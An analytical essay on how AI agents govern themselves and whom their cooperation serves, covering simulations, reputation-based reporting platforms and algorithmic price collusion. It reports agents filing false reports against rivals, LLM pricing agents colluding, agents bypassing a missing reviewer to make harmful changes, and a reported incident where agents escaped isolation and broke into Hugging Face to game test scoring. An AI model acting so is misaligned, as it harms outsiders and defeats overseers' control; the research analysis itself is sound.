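The game's rules make a single ruler very likely. The game starts with nine independent agents, and each time one of them concedes to another, the number of independent agents falls by one. That number can never rise, because subordinates can't rebel, so after eight concessions only one independent agent is left. The agents also can't form an alliance of equals or organise a boycott, so submission is their only protection. The rules also explain some of the fall in violence, since subordinates may not resist or attack their ruler.

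The prompts supplied much of Hobbes's psychology. They told agents to be self-centred, to distrust strangers and to value glory above their own lives, and even used the word "commonwealth". Hunger doesn't explain the robberies, because ten units of land yield an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent eats.

GPT-3.5 had almost certainly seen accounts of Hobbes in training, and Dai and colleagues didn't test whether it was repeating his story. Two of their results suggest that it was doing more than that, because a model repeating the story should have ended with a ruler even when the experimenters changed the settings. With almost no memory of past events, the agents took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, compared with about 21 normally. When the experimenters limited the model to its likelier answers, the agents only robbed and resisted, which delayed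 or prevented the rise of a ruler.

But these results also make it doubtful that the agents accepted a sovereign through reasoning. The prompt told them to concede only after many defeats, and an agent without memory can't know how many it has suffered. If the most likely answer was to resist, some agents may have submitted by chance, and the rules then made their submission permanent.

*MASS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer simulation. Agents spent about 23 per cent of their resources on conflict under anarchy and less than 10 per cent once a government had emerged. Emergence World, a company's demonstration from May and September 2026, provides less evidence about where government comes from, because it had few runs and its agents had laws and voting from the start.

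### Rules that agents write for themselves

A group can agree on rules without a ruler, and AI agents often seem to need such rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier simulation called GovSim, in which agents with equal rights shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Only a small fraction of models kept the resource from running out. Most of the others failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of overuse.

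In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared two sources of rules. In one condition, six agents started with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, which the group decided on by majority vote. In the other, a language model wrote many constitutions beforehand, tested them in simulation and improved the ones that scored best. The experimenters then imposed the best version on the agents. In a third condition, the agents had no constitution.

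The agents played three games. In the first, they gathered materials on a grid and could attack or steal. In the second, they contributed to a common fund and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent. In the third, they traded goods in pairs. The score, which had a maximum of about 0.60, rewarded productivity and survival and deducted points for harm.

The constitution found by search scored 0.46 on the grid, against 0.32 for the ones that agents wrote themselves. It also won in the common fund, by 0.47 to 0.38. In trading, none of the conditions differed reliably. Then Niranjani and colleagues changed how much the common fund multiplied contributions, without changing the constitution that the search had found:

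| Each token contributed becomes | No constitution | Written by the agents | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tokens | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 token | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 tokens | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the bottom row, every contribution destroys value. The imposed constitution still required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who didn't, so it went from the best result to the worst. The agents who wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and take it into account.

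The two kinds of constitution also differed in how they dealt with offenders. For the common fund, the constitution found by search included a rule that agents spend a token to punish anybody who gave less than the maximum. In 30 runs, deliberating agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. They did mention a 5 per cent penalty in one rule, so they weren't against all sanctions, but they tended not to say who would impose them.

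Niranjani and colleagues think that a self-governing group is reluctant to adopt sanctions against its own members, and that this reluctance doesn't affect an outside search. That is plausible, since anyone who votes for punishment may later have to give up resources to carry it out, or be punished themselves. But people do sometimes vote for sanctions. The groups in Ostrom's laboratory that could talk and choose their own system of fines did well.

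The experiment suggests other explanations. Only ten of the 30 runs used the common fund, the only game with a built-in way to pay for punishment. In that game, an overseer also removed the poorest player every ten rounds, which gave agents a good reason not to spend tokens on punishing. The search could test a punishment rule many times before adopting it, while the agents had only a few votes in a single game.

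### Electing a manager

A group can also elect one member to do the punishing. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five agents. In each round an agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a fund, which grew by 60 per cent before everyone shared it equally. Every five rounds the group elected a manager, who saw what each agent gave and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on rewards gave its target 3.

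This manager is much weaker than Hobbes's sovereign. An agent that gives nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 13.6, because it would have got only 6.4 back. The manager has to spend 5 tokens to cancel that gain, and it can do this for only two complete free-riders a round. This spending also comes out of the manager's own earnings, so a selfish manager, like a selfish peer, would prefer not to punish.

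Seyedin and colleagues, who count any contribution above zero as cooperation, report that Grok 3 agents cooperated 16 per cent of the time without a manager and 100 per cent with one. But in that comparison, only the agents with a manager could talk to one another. When Grok agents could talk but had no manager, they cooperated 95 per cent of the time, so talk probably explains most of the rise.

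Mixed groups, each containing five of the six models tested, allow a cleaner comparison because they could talk with or without a manager. Every mixture cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time with an elected manager. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mixture that included Qwen Plus, which gave nothing when playing silently with copies of itself. It was half a point lower in the mixture without Qwen.

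The researchers conclude that peers can restrain one defector but not two. They cite a group where four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing in nearly every round without a manager. But one of the mixtures that got worse contained Qwen and not Grok, the other habitual defector, so who the peers are also seems to matter.

The elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups of one model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and incumbents won 44 of 48 elections in mixed groups. Challengers split the opposing vote, and the incumbent could vote for itself. Voters also had little reason to replace a manager when nearly everyone was cooperating, so these results don't necessarily mean that the elections failed.

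Paying the manager 5 tokens a round had a clearer effect. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered favours for votes in private messages. When the manager was paid, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, leaving GPT-4o as the only model that didn't. The parties kept 18 per cent of the deals the researchers could trace to the end. A salary gives agents a reason to want the job, which is useful if the work is costly, but it doesn't give them a reason to do it well.

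The figures are rough. Each set-up had five runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between them. Gemini agents without a manager or any communication cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another, although the conditions appear to have been the same.

### Whom should a platform believe?

A manager who can see every contribution knows who broke the rules, but on a large platform the only witnesses may be other agents, and they may lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies this problem in three settings. Marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users, chatbots competed to give the better answer to a request, and fishing agents shared a lake. All had to follow rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Any agent could report another, and agents removed by the platform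 earned nothing more.

Half the agents in each group were meant to be bad. The researchers made them either by training a model on material unrelated to the settings, such as bad medical advice and insecure computer code, or by prompting it to win at all costs. In some of these prompts, they also hinted at abusing the reports or asked for it outright.

At first, the platform removed any agent that somebody reported. The agents trained on bad advice soon filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so. On social media and among the chatbots, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same bad agents mostly told the truth. A selfish marketer gains from the removal of any competitor, but a selfish fisher wants to remove the agents who really do overfish, because they harm everyone who shares the lake.

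The obvious remedy is to check reports before acting on them. The platform used a small language model to examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. This helped, but false reporters faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing anyone whose report the model rejected. This stopped the liars, but it also removed honest agents who had made a mistaken report.

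Their best remedy keeps a record of how reliable each reporter has been:

1. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused. A new agent starts with a reliability of two thirds.
2. Once the suspicion score reaches two thirds, the verifier examines the accused. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check.
3. If the verifier finds a clear violation, the platform removes the accused.
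4. The platform then updates the reliability of everyone who made the report, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

In the simple version, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reliability of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). A liar can exploit this by mixing in true reports. Someone who makes one true report for every two false ones never falls below one third. The improved version makes each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, reliability falls like this for an agent that makes no true reports:

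| False reports so far | Simple version | Escalating version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

After an agent lies once, the platform won't check its accusation until it receives a second report, from that agent or someone else. After three lies, the platform gives the agent's reports almost no weight. But it never removes an agent for bad reports, so an agent that makes an honest mistake loses only influence.

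The next table shows how well each method removed offenders and spared the innocent. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. In the first three columns, the bad agents were trained on unrelated bad material. In the last column, they were explicitly prompted to abuse the reports.

| The platform | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Chatbots told to abuse reports |
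|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checks first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Checks and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Checks and weighs reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| The same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations that Ye and Steinhardt tested. Removing false reporters works very well against agents that lie constantly, but does worse than chance when bad agents are harder to tell from honest ones that make mistakes. A platform that doesn't know which kind of bad agent it will face should probably prefer the escalating version.

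All of this depends on the verifier. The experiment didn't test whether a clever agent could learn to deceive the verifier instead of the other agents. Removed agents also couldn't return in the experiment, but on a real platform, a liar whose word no longer counts could open a new account and start again at two thirds, unless the platform ties accounts to lasting identifiers.

### Is the platform already a sovereign?

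The platform is a ruler within its own borders. Agents report offences, but only the platform can remove an agent, and in every version except the crudest, its verifier decides who is guilty. This is roughly the reverse of Hadfield and Weingast's model, where a common body only judges and the members punish offenders.

The platform still depends on its members because it examines only agents that someone reports. If agents keep quiet, offences go unpunished. Reporting is less of a burden than punishing, so the platform requires less of its members than a boycott would. Agents in the experiment also had a selfish reason to report, because they competed with those they accused.

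A group without a sovereign could publish the same reliability records, along with the verifier's findings, and let each agent decide whom to deal with. That might work for traders, but it wouldn't protect the fishery, because an agent can catch all the fish in a lake without anyone else's cooperation.

### One authority, several or none

Proposals for governing AI agents differ in how much they leave to a central body, and the right amount probably depends on what is going wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that only need to coordinate may do without an authority. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared teams of agents working on shared tasks, and their work scored 0.875 for quality when agents could choose to sit out a task and 0.767 when a coordinator excluded them.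 However, the agents in these teams had no conflicting interests, so none of them gained by cheating.

The case for a single authority is strongest where there is conflict. Such an authority can stop an agent that doesn't need anyone's goodwill, and it can apply the same rules to everyone. But those rules may be wrong. The imposed constitution that kept requiring wasteful contributions included no way to detect the mistake, and agents under a single authority can't leave for a better one. No single body now has power over agents that run in different countries for different companies.

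**Competing platforms** would let agents or their owners leave. A platform that removed honest agents would lose them to its rivals, so it would have a reason to judge carefully. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) sets up a simulation of this kind, in which 30 agents can found governing centres, step down from them, and join or leave those that others run. But agents that want to cheat may pick the most lenient platform. In a two-group game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini agents mostly avoided the group that could punish them. And when an agent on one platform cheats an agent on another, the platforms have no common judge, much like Hobbes's kings.

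Another proposal is **common rules with decentralised enforcement**. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses markets designed for agents, where auctions could share out resources and partial separation from the human economy could limit the damage from failures. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes what it calls "the sword without the sovereign", in which people would set the basic rules and smart contracts would enforce them on every agent. Smart contracts are programs on a shared computer network that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold.

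A smart contract can hold a deposit and pay it to the victim once a breach is established. It can check whether a payment arrived, but somebody still has to judge whether a report was honest or a product claim was true.

If that judge makes errors, the deposit has to be larger, and honest agents sometimes lose theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that a cheat gains 2, and that the judge convicts 60 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest agents. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 50 percentage points, so the deposit has to be at least 4 to deter it. With a deposit of 4, honest agents lose an average of 0.4 a round to false convictions. Contracts that nobody can alter would also keep enforcing a bad rule, as the imposed constitution did, but a body that could alter them would have some of the power that the design was meant to avoid.

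## Whom does cooperation among AI agents serve?

A rule can work well for the agents that follow it and badly for everyone else, as in Axelrod's example of firms that collude on prices. So evidence that AI agents can cooperate without a ruler doesn't show that anyone else should want them to.

### The same mechanisms hold a cartel together

A cartel is a group of sellers that limit competition among themselves. The argument that it can use every mechanism available to an honest group has three steps:

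1. Cooperation lasts when each member of a group would lose more by defecting than it would gain.
2. These are the members' own gains and losses. Harm to outsiders makes no difference unless members care about it or outsiders can respond.
3. So whatever sustains cooperation that helps outsiders can also sustain cooperation that harms them.

Suppose two sellers face the farmers' payoffs. Each gets 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. As with the farmers, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation, here high prices, if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If high prices take 6 a round from customers, the sellers together gain 4, so there is a net loss of 2. The threshold depends only on the sellers' payoffs, so it would still be 0.5 if customers lost much more.

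Conventions, reputation and trust leave out the interests of outsiders in the same way. Two sellers can have a convention that one serves the north and the other the south, and Lewis's definition covers only what those two expect and prefer. Within a cartel, sellers earn a good reputation by never undercutting the others. Ann can trust Ben, in any of the three senses, while they cheat Carl together.

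Cartels can still be harder to sustain than honest trade. The Maghribi merchants could freely write to one another about a cheat, but a cartel that accuses a member of undercutting may expose itself to the authorities. New sellers can also enter the market, and customers can stop buying. But these protections depend on outsiders, who may not know that anything is wrong.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

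Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. Two programs sold similar products and set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price for a single round was about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

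The programs used Q-learning, like the agents in Long's simulation of Hobbes. Each could choose among 15 prices, remembered only the two prices from the round before, and experimented less over time. The programs eventually earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would have made, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they experimented.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that it would earn more by charging less. But Calvano and colleagues found good evidence that punishment kept their programs' prices high. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Programs without a memory couldn't punish, and their prices stayed close to competitive. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' share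 of the extra monopoly profit fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

The programs took between about 400,000 and several million rounds to settle down, so it was doubtful whether firms could use them in practice.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could write itself plans for the next round. Each had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

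The agents still charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. Agents told not to undermine profitability earned close to the monopoly profit. The average price was lower, at 1.69, among agents who were instead reminded that undercutting their rival would usually increase sales.

Some of the agents' plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while a plan to undercut the rival lowered it by 0.038. Each change was about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup.

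It is less clear whether the agents punished each other enough to deter price cuts. With the first prompt, if one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent on average in the next round. Part of that response persisted, but it looks too mild to make undercutting unprofitable. Prices may have stayed high because the agents overestimated how strongly their rival would retaliate, but customers pay too much whatever the cause.

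In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Collusion seems to be harder in larger or more varied markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup was 36 per cent with three agents, 11 with four and 3 with five. A language model and a Q-learning program couldn't sustain high prices together, because the Q-learner didn't respond to the model's attempts to cooperate.

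The evidence on patience is mixed. In that experiment, agents charged less when their instructions gave them a lower discount factor. But when Fish and colleagues told agents only that earlier profits were better than later ones, prices barely changed.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market or by proposing prices to each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several products divided the market among themselves. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

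The owners need not intend any of this. A merchant might ask a language model whether it would collude, as Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, and be told that it would not. If many merchants then used such models in good faith, their customers could still pay more. Customers' own agents may not protect them either. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

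### Help that bypasses the rules

Agents can also harm outsiders by being helpful to one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate tasks in a shared software project. Alice needs a change to a file that belongs to Bob. She doesn't have permission to edit it, and her instructions are to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm other teams. After two tasks the reviewer becomes unavailable. Bob can still make the change for Alice without breaking any access rule, but then nobody checks whether it damages an absent third team's service.

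Bob gains nothing by helping Alice, because they share no reward and he never needs anything from her. Even so, across four models, Bob made the change in 47 per cent of the tasks without a reviewer and explicitly refused in only 1 per cent. In about half of the cases where he made the change, he acted on a request that Alice had sent to the reviewer, not to him. In a second test, based on real open-source projects, he made the change 70 per cent of the time.

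Some tasks contained a trap, meaning that the obvious change would break the absent team's service but a safe alternative existed. The last two columns of the table show how often Bob's favours on these tasks caused harm, with and without traps in the first two tasks, which took place while the reviewer was still working.

| Model | Tasks with a favour (no early traps) | Harmful favours, no early traps | Harmful favours, early traps |
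|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 0% | 1% |

Choudhury and colleagues then tested stated norms on the GPT model, which did favours in 86 per cent of tasks when given no norm. Telling the agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped Alice from asking Bob. But he could still see her requests on their shared channel, and he made the change in 61 per cent of tasks. The share of harmful favours hardly changed. Telling the agents to edit only what their own task required, which restricted the helper too, ended the favours.

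Part of the harm occurred because Bob normally didn't learn what his changes did to the absent team. When he received reports showing which earlier changes had broken another team's tests, the harmful share of his favours on trap tasks fell from 44 to 21 per cent, and he did more favours. These follow-up tests used only one model, with 20 runs per condition.

Helping was also a low priority for Bob. When he had only four turns per task instead of 15, he did no favours unless his instructions told him to help.

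### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents organised itself during a security test at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 then helped break into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

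Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together to find a way to get passing scores anyway. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage what they shared, though they still had conflicts and duplicated work.

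Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer, sometimes with considerable pressure.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. METR reports that the agents recognised this was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the information would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers.

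Within days, the group had conventions, a division of labour and members who gave up their own chances for the others, without the ruler Hobbes would have expected it to need. The coordinator depended on other agents to accept its assignments. The order the agents created served their own group, but it harmed Hugging Face.

We can learn much less from the incident about agents with opposed interests. These agents ran on models from one company and had much the same goal, and a method that worked for one could help the rest, so most of them were more like Hume's rowers than his farmers. The order also lasted only a few days, so it might not have survived a serious dispute.

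The 90 per cent figure covers agents that were already active on the board, and most agents in the test never used the board. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that these analysts were often unreliable. METR is also unsure how much the coordination helped, since the agents in the test hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring system by the end of the period it studied.

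### Cooperation that outsiders can inspect

One response is to keep agents apart, but that would also sacrifice useful cooperation. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required, Bob stopped doing harmful favours, but Alice could hardly ever finish her work without the reviewer. Separation may not prevent the harm either, since the pricing agents had no way to talk and OpenAI's agents found a way to talk that they weren't supposed to have. Mixing different kinds of agent can disrupt a cartel, but Saab and Abdallah's mixed groups also had trouble agreeing on a harmless label.

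The alternative is to let agents cooperate where outsiders can see the effects. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models as pricing agents. The most collusive one accurately reported that it meant to cooperate but gave an unreliable account of how it reached its prices. The model with the most reliable account also charged more than the competitive price, so an inspector has to look at the prices too.

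Choudhury and colleagues propose that an agent be allowed to do a favour outside its own task only after a test shows that no third party would lose by it. They prove that this rule prevents harm if the test never passes a harmful change and the ordinary workflow is safe, but they didn't try the rule out. The test also requires somebody to know who might be affected. Reports after the event are easier to provide, but in their experiment a fifth of the favours on trap tasks still did harm.

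*Institutional AI* proposes governing markets through public "governance graphs". Making the rules public helps outsiders object to them, but publishing the agents' own programs could make collusion easier. Two sellers could use a version of Tennenholtz's program that charges the monopoly price if the other program is identical and a low price otherwise. If they can read each other's programs, each can be sure that the other will charge the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises businesses not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat this as a form of communication between competitors. It would probably be better to show pricing programs to regulators but not to rivals.

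Inspection also protects outsiders only if they can act on what they find. A regulator that misses some collusion needs heavier penalties to deter it, just as a sovereign who misses some breaches does, but the regulator may not be able to impose any. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy usually targets explicit agreements, and two programs can learn to punish each other's price cuts without making one.
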